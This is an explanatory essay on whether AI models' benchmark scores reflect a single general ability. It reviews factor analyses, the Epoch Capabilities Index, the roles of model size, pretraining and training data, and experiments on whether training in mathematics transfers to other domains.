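| A general factor that works through six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus six correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The structure with six unrelated factors predicts well because a model's other answers on a benchmark are a good guide to its next answer on that benchmark. But it has the worst fit because it implies that scores on different benchmarks are unrelated. The structures with correlated factors are flexible enough to match the observed correlations closely, but they predict poorly, which suggests that they are fitting noise.

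Hardy and colleagues prefer the fifth structure in the table, known as a bifactor model. It treats an AI model's success on a science question as depending on the general factor, a factor specific to the question's benchmark, and chance. The structure with only a general factor fits almost as well, so a single number for each AI model summarizes much of its performance, but not all of it.

There are reasons to be cautious about the best-fitting structure. In human data, bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor, and nobody has studied whether they do so for AI. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures could still fit well, so the benchmark factors may not correspond neatly to the skills the benchmarks are named after. The leaderboard's models are also not typical of AI models in general, since many are slight variations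 on a few originals. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, also found a dominant factor on this leaderboard, but regards it as largely a proxy for model size.

The leaderboard's ranking can be imprecise even if there is a strong general factor. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models again by their estimated general factor, after adjusting for variables such as who submitted them. The new ranking correlated with the leaderboard's at 0.86, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the new top 1%.

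### Is the common factor weakening?

Human abilities change slowly, but AI companies release new models every few months, so researchers can check whether the common factor is changing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that this factor peaked between 2023 and early 2024 and has since declined as companies began to specialise. If so, a single measure of AI ability will become less useful.

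Krakauer collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the table is empty. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82. The main analysis uses five benchmarks:

- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects
- GSM8K, mathematics word problems at primary-school level
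- MATH, competition mathematics
- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond, very hard science questions

Only 19 models had scores on all five. Among these, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

Some of that 90% comes from general progress over time. A child's height and vocabulary both increase with age, so they correlate strongly across a school even if tall children know no more words than others of the same age. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. All ten correlations remained positive, with an average of 0.71, and the share of the first component fell to 77%. So models that were good for their time at one thing were usually good for their time at the others. (If progress did not follow a straight line, some of the time trend is still in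 that figure.)

The evidence for a decline comes from analysing each period separately. For this analysis, Krakauer excluded GPQA Diamond and used the 22 models with complete scores on the other four benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

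The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension was starting to separate these models from those that rely more on what they learned in training.

Four models are far too few to show this. Even if four benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would usually account for much more than a quarter of the variance in a small sample, because some of the scores would correlate by chance. Krakauer calculates that chance alone would push the share above 45% one time in twenty with 22 models, above 61% with eight and above 64% with seven. The threshold would be higher still with four. The 64% in the last row is therefore compatible with either no common factor or a strong one. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small for a statistical test and calls the second dimension suggestive.

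Krakauer's figures for the second component also contain a mistake. The paper gives the component's size in the last period as 1.88, but with four benchmarks, the sizes of all the components must add up to 4. The first component makes up 64% of that total, or 2.56, which leaves at most 1.44 for the others. The 1.88 figure appears to be too large by a factor of 4/3, so it is safer to use the percentages.

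The fall from 92% to 80% between the two middle periods is based on more data. On all five benchmarks, with seven models in each period, the fall is from 92% to 77%. Krakauer regards this as a real divergence between models, since a period of a few months leaves little time for general progress. But the samples are still tiny. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.90 among eight models, their correlation among the next seven would have to be below about 0.16 for the difference to be statistically significant. Averaging over several pairs of benchmarks helps somewhat, but not enough to make a fall of this size convincing. Krakauer also notes that the figure for all the models is 77% after removing the time trend, and takes this as a sign that the field is now at the lower level. But that calculation combines models from every period, so it can't show change over time.

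### A decline without specialisation

The share could fall even if companies were not specialising, because correlations also shrink when test-takers become more alike. Suppose that each benchmark score is the sum of a common part and a part specific to that benchmark, and that the specific part always has a variance of 1. If the common part has a variance of 9, any two benchmarks correlate at 9/10, or 0.9. With four benchmarks, the first component then accounts for (1 + 3 × 0.9)/4, or 92.5%, of the variance. If a later group of models is more closely matched, so that the common part has a variance of only 1, the correlation drops to 1/2 and the share to 62.5%.

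These shares are very close to Krakauer's 92% and 64%, but in this example the abilities are exactly as specialised as before. The models differ less in overall ability, so their particular strengths and weaknesses make up more of the difference between them.

Something like this probably happened. Krakauer gives each model an overall score from 0 for the weakest to 100 for the strongest. The period with the 92% share includes Llama 2 70B Chat, which scores 0, and GPT-4, which scores 58. Two models from the last period, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, both score 100. Scores also bunch together when the best models get nearly everything right, and a benchmark on which every model gets the same score can't correlate with other benchmarks.

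Another way to look for a decline is to add the models one at a time in order of release and recalculate the share each time. On the same four benchmarks, the share peaks at 95.5% in early 2024, ends at 93.3%, and never falls below 90%. This is not strong evidence against a decline either, because the weak early models stay in the sample and keep the differences in overall ability large.

Krakauer also reports that the common factor changed character when DeepSeek V3 was added to the sample, citing a 6.4-degree rotation in the weights of the five benchmarks. But a rotation that small leaves the weights almost the same (the cosine between the two sets is 0.994, where 1 means identical). The change also depends heavily on that one model, since removing it from the full sample rotates the weights by 5.6 degrees.

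Zhu's snapshot is a better guide to how strongly scores correlated after reasoning models arrived, because it has many more models and benchmarks than Krakauer's last period. The first component still accounts for nearly 80% of the variance, and the average correlation of 0.79 is close to the 0.82 that Krakauer found across all periods. The two studies used different models and mostly different benchmarks, so a modest decline is possible, but the correlations show no sign of having collapsed.

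### What is left after removing the common factor

A common factor that accounts for 90% of the variance leaves 10% for everything else. To see whether this remainder has any structure, Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and calculated the correlations again. Two pairs stood out:

- MATH and GPQA Diamond, which Krakauer calls the reasoning pair, correlated at 0.59.
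- GSM8K and HumanEval, the execution pair, correlated at 0.53.

Most correlations between a benchmark in one pair and a benchmark in the other were negative. The strongest was −0.80, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. MMLU belonged to neither pair. The correlation averaged −0.24 across all ten combinations of the five benchmarks.

Krakauer infers from the negative correlations left after removing the common factor that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but removing the factor itself produces negative correlations. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. When five quantities with equal variances always add up to zero,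 their average correlation is exactly −1/4. Krakauer's −0.24 is therefore what one would expect with or without trade-offs.

The correlations from before the subtraction support the same conclusion. When Krakauer had removed only the time trend, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.47. Models that were good for their time at hard science questions also tended to be better than usual at simple mathematics problems, though by less than one would expect from the other correlations.

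The two pairs are more interesting than the average, because the subtraction doesn't explain why these particular benchmarks correlate. But the pairs may not be stable. Between the two middle periods, the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.13 within the reasoning pair and from 0.41 to 0.32 within the execution pair. Each correlation is based on seven models.

The pairs may also have little to do with reasoning and execution. GSM8K and MATH are in different pairs, though both test mathematics. GSM8K and HumanEval are fairly easy for recent models, while MATH and GPQA Diamond are harder. If difficulty explains the pairing, the pairs could appear even if models differed in only one ability.

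### Fitting one number to each model

To see how, we need a formula that relates ability to scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use

score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model gets 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Far below that point its score is close to zero, and far above it the score levels off near 100%.

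Consider two benchmarks with a slope of 1, one with a difficulty of 1 and the other with a difficulty of 3.

| Capability of model | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 5% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 95% | 73% |

Raising capability from 0 to 2 adds 46 points on the easy benchmark and 22 on the hard one, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds 22 and 46. A single principal component can only describe scores that change in fixed proportion to each other, so it can't fully describe these curves. With several easy benchmarks and several hard ones, the easy ones would still correlate with each other after the first component was removed, and so would the hard ones. An analyst might mistake the two groups for separate skills, even though a single number determines every score in the table. This could explain Krakauer's pairs, though nobody has shown that it does.

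Ho and colleagues developed their method to track progress over many years, which no single benchmark can do because a benchmark is useful only while some models fail it. If some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, researchers can tell from their scores how much harder the new one is. By chaining such comparisons, researchers can put models on one scale even if those models have no benchmarks in common.

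The data included 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the formula's predictions closest to the real scores. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The fit is good for such a simple formula. Ho and colleagues report an average R², the share of the variation in scores that the formula's predictions account for, of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. However, the formula had about 250 adjustable numbers, and they were set using the same scores on which R² was calculated. The sample also includes models of very different ages, which makes a single scale appear to fit better than it would among models of similar ability.

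Predicting a measure that wasn't used to fit the capability scores is a harder test of them. Other researchers had estimated how long a task each model can complete, measured by the time the task takes a person. The capability scores predicted the logarithm of these times with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same analysis.

Zhu's tests support the same conclusion. Zhu set aside each of the four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation. Using three factors raised this only to 81%, and with some other prediction methods the extra factors made the results worse.

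Ho and colleagues say that one number can't fully describe what a model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Companies may be focusing on different skills, and an analysis of nearly the same data found a second component consistent with this.

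### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI, where several of the paper's authors work, uses the same formula in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. *Methodology* explains that the index includes a model only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end is weak evidence of a model's capability. The current version also calculates a range of plausible values for each model instead of only a best estimate.

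A benchmark's slope determines how sharply its expected score rises with the index. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. As a model goes from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. So even if a single number determined every score, the same improvement could look gradual on one benchmark and sudden on another.

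The existence of an index is not evidence that AI has a single general ability, because the formula assigns one capability to each model by assumption and would do so even if the benchmarks were unrelated. We can judge whether that assumption is reasonable only by how good the predictions are. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same.

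The scale has no natural zero or unit either. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, while Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark at 0. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty on their scale would leave the predictions unchanged, but it would change GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 from 66% (2.65 against 1.60) to 9% (12.65 against 11.60). The index can rank models and compare the gaps between them, but "twice as capable" has no meaning on it. It therefore can't supply the scale that Chalmers's proportionality thesis needs.

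## What does the common factor in AI scores measure?

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and there are at least six possible reasons for this.

| Possible reason | How it would make scores correlate |
|---|---|
| One underlying ability | Every benchmark draws on it, and some models have more of it |
| Model size | Larger models do better at everything |
| Release date | Newer models do better at everything |
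| Shared training data | A large collection of text covers many subjects, so a better collection improves many scores |
| Developers who improve everything at once | Companies with more money train their models harder in every skill |
| Similar benchmarks | The tests mostly ask for the same thing |

Several of these could be true together. A larger model might do better at everything because size gives it more of a single ability, or because it has room for more separate skills. Even if we knew that the largest models do best, we would still have to ask whether their skills improve as a unit or independently.

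### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names these two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only increase this ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and models are good at many things only because customers want them to be and developers do all of that work.

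AI has looked like both at different times. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Later, language models that had only learned to predict web text overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. OpenAI's chief scientist takes a view close to the deep one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), writing that AI companies use various methods, but mostly to harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of data. Dhar and colleagues argue instead that breadth comes from learning many tasks rather than from an underlying intelligence.

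A strong common factor can easily arise even when training in one skill does not improve the others. Suppose many labs each train a model in five unrelated skills, and each score is the lab's budget plus random noise. The budget has a variance of 4 across labs, and the noise, which is independent for each skill, has a variance of 1, so each score has a variance of 5. Any two scores have only the budget in common, so they correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. The first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5, or 84%, of the variance, about as much as in real benchmark data. Yet if a lab gave its model extra training in one skill, the other four scores would not change.

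We can turn this into a deep world by replacing only the budget with a single ability with the same variance. The table below compares the two.

| | Contingent world | Deep world |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between any two skills | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of the first component | 84% | 84% |
| Correlation between two skills among labs with equal budgets | 0 | 0, if budget determines ability |
| Effect on the other four skills of successful training in one | None | They improve too |
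| Correlation of the five skills with a sixth that no lab has paid for | 0 | 0.8 |

The third row means we can't settle the matter by comparing labs with equal resources. If money buys a single ability, labs with equal budgets have models of equal ability, and their scores differ only by noise. Comparing models of equal size has the same problem, because size could be a cause of general ability instead of an alternative explanation for the common factor.

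AI could keep improving at almost everything in either world. But Epoch AI points out that in a contingent world developers must pay for every improvement on every benchmark, so broad progress would last only while they could afford it.

### How much does model size explain?

Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), looked for a common factor in 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. They started with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed apparent near copies of others, leaving 591. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower factors modelled on human abilities, but found only one, which combined subject knowledge with reading.

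A model's score on the general factor correlated at 0.54 with its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Ilić and Gignac estimated that size accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in general ability. They didn't know how much data each model had learned from, which also matters.

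Kearns makes the stronger claim that the common factor is largely a proxy for model size. The evidence comes from 4,395 models and 19 kinds of puzzle, such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the puzzles shared, and the number of parameters explained 47% of the variation between models on this factor. When an analysis leaves out size, the effects of size show up in a factor that looks like an ability.

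Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. It assumes that each model has five capabilities, and that each capability is

w × log(number of parameters) + a part that size does not explain

where w is a weight that can differ between capabilities. A model's result on each kind of puzzle is a weighted sum of the five capabilities, plus an error specific to that puzzle. Kearns also adjusts the scores for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped relation between ability and scores. In this model, the dominant factor disappears, and the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion.

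But in a version that adjusted the scores and left out size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the dominant factor disappeared because of the adjustment for guessing and S-shaped curves, and including size made almost no difference. The new factors all increase with size, so something general may still underlie them.

Kearns also removed the effect of size from each score directly, and the average correlation between puzzles fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, as expected if size explains about half of the common factor. When scores correlate at 0.64, the common factor accounts for 64% of each score's variance, and the other 36% is specific to each puzzle. Removing 47% of the common part leaves 33.7% of the original variance, so the expected correlation is 33.7/(33.7 + 36), or 0.48.

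Kearns's test of prediction supports the same conclusion. For each of the 19 kinds of puzzle, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores to relate those capabilities to the remaining puzzle, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model and 1.47 for a method based on principal components. Separating size from capabilities may improve predictions, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one kind of puzzle. Predictions from size alone were much worse, with an average error of 3.56, and were the worst of the three for all 19 puzzles. If the common factor were only the number of parameters, size should have predicted scores about as well as the other puzzles did.

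However, parameter count is only a rough measure of scale. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much data and computing power were used to train them, and these differences could explain much of the remaining correlation.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found a smaller role for size. It divided benchmark scores into eight factors, and on seven of them the best models were fairly small (7 to 13 billion parameters), with training that suited the skill. This seems to fit a contingent world, but the analysis used varimax rotation, which spreads the variance over several uncorrelated factors and so tends to hide a general one.

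### Is it the ability to predict text?

Pachocki's view suggests, more specifically, that the single ability could be skill at predicting text. Language models first learn to predict text in pretraining, and the pretraining loss measures how badly they predict new text. If the common factor is simply this skill, models with a lower loss should have higher scores.

Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) says that the pretraining loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But most models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. This stage doesn't affect the pretraining loss, but it can change benchmark scores a lot, as illustrated by the figures for four OpenAI models in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a news report on Kaplan's article.

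| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text, but it scores 12 points below o3. GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at prediction, but their scores are 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gap to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same prediction loss, yet their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

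So the common factor isn't just skill at predicting text, but these figures fit two explanations. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming may teach a model to think problems through carefully, which would help with almost any task. Or companies may have used reinforcement learning to train their models in many separate skills.

Pretraining may also explain more of the differences among the newest models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, though, and a model that gets better at predicting code may not improve as much at predicting other text.

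### Newer models and better data

The common factor may also reflect release date, since new models are usually better than old ones. Subtracting a straight-line time trend from the scores can't fully remove this effect, because progress has not been steady. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024.

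The date stands in for whatever companies have learned to do better, including choosing training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published model-building methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale they tried, models trained on newer data needed about a twelfth of the computing power to reach the same average, a 12-fold gain in efficiency. Newer methods brought a 3.7-fold gain.

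Better data can raise average scores without any change in the model's size or design. This can produce a common factor, because models trained on better text tend to do better on many benchmarks. But an average over ten benchmarks doesn't show whether better text on one subject improved performance on another, because the better text may cover every subject.

### Achievement or intelligence?

Scores will also correlate if the benchmarks resemble one another. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor in ten popular benchmarks and regard it as a limitation of the benchmarks, since many of them measure the same thing. In Ilić and Gignac's study, the three tests of subject knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test for ranking models. None of the study's 12 tests involved spatial abilities, which are an important part of human intelligence tests.

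AI scores correlate more strongly than human ones partly because the AI tests are longer. The typical test in this study had about 300 questions, far more than people could answer without getting tired, and longer tests give more precise scores. Among the six tests with the fewest questions, the average correlation was 0.63 instead of 0.73. That is still higher than the 0.55 to 0.60 that Ilić and Gignac report for the verbal parts of a common human intelligence test, so test length and similarity probably don't explain all of the difference.

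Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence", and they leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired through training. An intelligence test should present problems that are new to the person taking it, and it's hard to be sure that anything is new to a model that has learned from so much text. They mention IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that this wasn't evidence of intelligence, because engineers had built Watson to answer that kind of question. He proposed giving computers new IQ tests, written by experts, that nobody had prepared them for.

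A common factor in achievement scores could appear whether or not learning transfers between subjects. Students at a good school may do well in every subject because each subject has a good teacher, or because what they learn in one class helps them in others.

Preparation can also make scores correlate less. If one model has practised the format of a particular benchmark and another has not, the first will have an advantage on that benchmark alone. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to give every model similar preparation before a test. The models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA agreed much better after this preparation, so some of the apparent differences in skill were due to familiarity with the tests. However, both benchmarks test mathematics, so the result is not evidence of an ability that covers distant subjects.

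### What makes Claude different

If a single ability determined every score, only noise would remain after removing the common factor. Epoch AI checked this with a principal component analysis of the scores it had collected, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores each. The first component accounted for about half the variance. This is a smaller share than in most of the other studies, perhaps because Epoch AI's benchmarks are more varied and include videos and games.

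The second component was about large enough that it probably wasn't due to chance. Models that scored high on it were good at operating a computer and managing a factory in a video game, but worse at understanding videos and solving the hardest mathematics problems. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

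Anthropic had concentrated on programming and other tasks with many steps, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. If one company can make its models especially good at some things, developers can do more than raise a single ability.

The evidence is weak even for that conclusion. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models. Similar models often come from the same company, so this method could exaggerate whatever distinguishes Claude. The pattern also doesn't show how good Claude would have been at mathematics without the training in programming, which may have helped.

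Companies' spending could be more informative about how widely the benefits of training spread. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in specialised training material for particular industries, which would be strange if any training improved every skill. But they might buy it because it improves the skills their customers want most, even if it also improves others.

### Experiments that could decide

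Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark whose questions weren't in their training data, and checking whether the scores correlate with the common factor. This benchmark corresponds to the sixth skill in the budget example. If no developer has paid for a skill and it still correlates with all the others, the correlation is hard to explain in a contingent world. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so the best-known unusual benchmarks may be misleading.

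A better test would be to change a model's training and measure the effect. Researchers can make two identical copies of a model, which they can't do with a person. They could train one copy in tax law and give the other the same amount of training in something else, as an active control. If the first copy did better than the second at chemistry and chess, the training in law must have caused it, apart from chance differences between the two runs.

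If narrow training on one skill didn't improve others, Epoch AI's deep world would be ruled out, because in that world no skill can improve alone. But there could still be a single ability that narrow training doesn't affect, which is what Jensen believed about g in people. To look for it, researchers could remove one subject from the training data and train a series of models on increasing amounts of everything else. If the models kept getting better at the missing subject, their general improvement must have spread to it. If they didn't, and the gains from narrow training didn't spread either, the contingent explanation would be much more likely. Researchers could adapt Patel and Han's method of training small models on different collections of text for this experiment.

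Researchers would have to choose the tests carefully. It's hard to remove all the chemistry from a large collection of text, since some of it will be in cookery books and crime novels. Models could also do better on chemistry questions just because they had become better at reading, as some children in the MORE trial may have done in mathematics. Puzzles in an invented subject, with rules the model has to learn during the test, would avoid the first problem but not the second.

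## Does training an AI model in one domain improve it in others?

AlphaGo is the usual example of an AI system whose skill doesn't transfer to other domains. Its neural networks took the position of the stones on a Go board as input and produced a choice of move and an estimate of who would win. They could not process a chess position or a question in English. In 2017 DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, showed that a single learning method could master Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), but it trained a separate network for each game, and each network's skill was limited to its own game.

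Language models, by contrast, improved at many tasks from training on one objective. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to predict the next piece of text in web pages, books and Wikipedia, yet it could translate, answer trivia questions and add two-digit numbers. However, pretraining is more like years of school than like a memory game, because text of that kind includes translations, quizzes and sums, and a model that learns to predict it gets practice at all of them.

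Neither AlphaGo nor GPT-3 shows whether skill spreads, because AlphaGo could only play Go and GPT-3 had already been trained on an enormous number of tasks. Since 2025, researchers have run many experiments in which they train a language model further on one subject and test it on others. These experiments are the closest counterpart to the human training trials.

### Training on mathematics alone

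Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways. Qwen3-14B-Base is a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is a base model, which means it has gone through pretraining but little or no later training. One copy was trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another was trained with supervised fine-tuning, which here meant learning to imitate correct worked solutions from a larger model.

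The table gives the percentage scores of the untrained model and the two trained copies.

| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
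| Tests that need little reasoning (average of four) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Imitation improved mathematics almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but it made the model worse at programming and much worse at simpler tasks such as following instructions. Researchers call such losses catastrophic forgetting. Reinforcement learning improved the scores in every row. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference across more than 20 reasoning models released by other teams. They suggest that imitation makes a model adopt someone else's way of writing, while reinforcement learning only adjusts what the model already does. Most of the words that reinforcement learning made more likely were ones that structure an argument, such as "But" and "So".

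After training on mathematics, the model's average score on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics rose from 30.2 to 51.0. (The paper prints the second figure as 60.0, which doesn't match the individual scores.) If people improved this much after a mathematics course, psychologists would have stopped doubting far transfer long ago. However, two thirds of the rise comes from the planning test, where the starting score of 10.7 looks wrong. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later trained the same base model on the same mathematics problems. Their trained model scored 66.1 on the planning test, close to the earlier 65.4, but their untrained model scored 54.3, not 10.7.

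One team found the untrained model very bad at planning and the other found it fairly good, most likely because they asked the questions or read the answers differently. A base model may work out an answer but not give it in the format the marking software expects, or ramble on after giving it. Further training in any subject can fix this, which looks like transfer if one compares only the scores. By the later measurement, training in mathematics improved planning by 12 points instead of 55. The average gain on the other three reasoning tests in the original experiment was 9.5 points.

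### An active control group for models

The untrained model in these comparisons is like a human control group that did nothing. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) added an active control, a copy trained on something other than mathematics. They trained copies of a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, using the same reinforcement learning procedure. One copy was trained on competition mathematics and rewarded for correct answers. Another was trained on ordinary chat requests and rewarded using scores from a second AI model, which had been trained on human preferences and was never given correct answers.

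| Test | Before training | Mathematics training | Chat training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (quality of conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Training in mathematics and training in chat each raised the programming score by 24 points. Chat training also produced nearly all of the gain on MATH500 that mathematics training did. The two copies of the model had different kinds of reward as well as different prompts, but Yin and colleagues also trained a copy on mathematics prompts using the chat copy's reward. It scored 78.8 on MATH500, so the mathematics prompts gave it no advantage there, though they helped a little on the harder AIME problems.

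This result shows that the content of the training made little difference, as the same result would in a human trial. The improvement still needs explaining, and better formatting accounts for very little of it. When Yin and colleagues checked the mistakes on MATH500, the untrained model had reasoned correctly but presented the answer wrongly on only 1.8% of the problems. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% in both copies.

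Perhaps mathematics and conversation both exercise some broad skill, such as working through a question in steps and staying on the subject. Or perhaps the model could already do most of this before the training, and almost any reinforcement learning makes it do so more consistently. The second explanation fits the speed of the improvement, since most of the gains in mathematics and programming appeared with only 1,000 prompts. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reviews results from other teams that also fit it. Some models got much better at mathematics after training on a single example, or with random or wrong rewards, even though random rewards can't teach mathematics. These effects were strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families, and most transfer experiments use Qwen models.

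### The same lessons for a different model

Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. This model had already been trained extensively to follow instructions. The table gives the change in each model's score, in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | +11.9 | +2.0 |
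| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −6.6 | −1.2 |

The two models moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. Qwen gained an average of 3.4 points across the 14, compared with 12 on the four mathematics tests. Most of the 3.4-point gain came from one test of answering questions in conversation, where Qwen rose from 11.8 to 53.6. Without that test, the average gain is 0.5. Gemma's results are weaker evidence because it improved so little in mathematics that it had hardly anything to transfer.

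In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also found little transfer in a model that had already learned to reason. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of a much larger one, and trained separate copies on 40,000 problems in mathematics, in programming, or in subjects that depend on knowledge. They compared each copy with the original on 16 benchmarks. Training in mathematics raised mathematics scores by 3.1 points and lowered the average on the other benchmarks by 1.8. Programming scores rose, so scores in law, medicine, finance and fact-checking must have fallen by more than 1.8 on average. Training in programming also made the model worse on these benchmarks.

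The result differed between models. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, both statistically significant. Still, the gap between the gain in mathematics and the gain elsewhere was about five points for each model. It widened during training and then levelled off.

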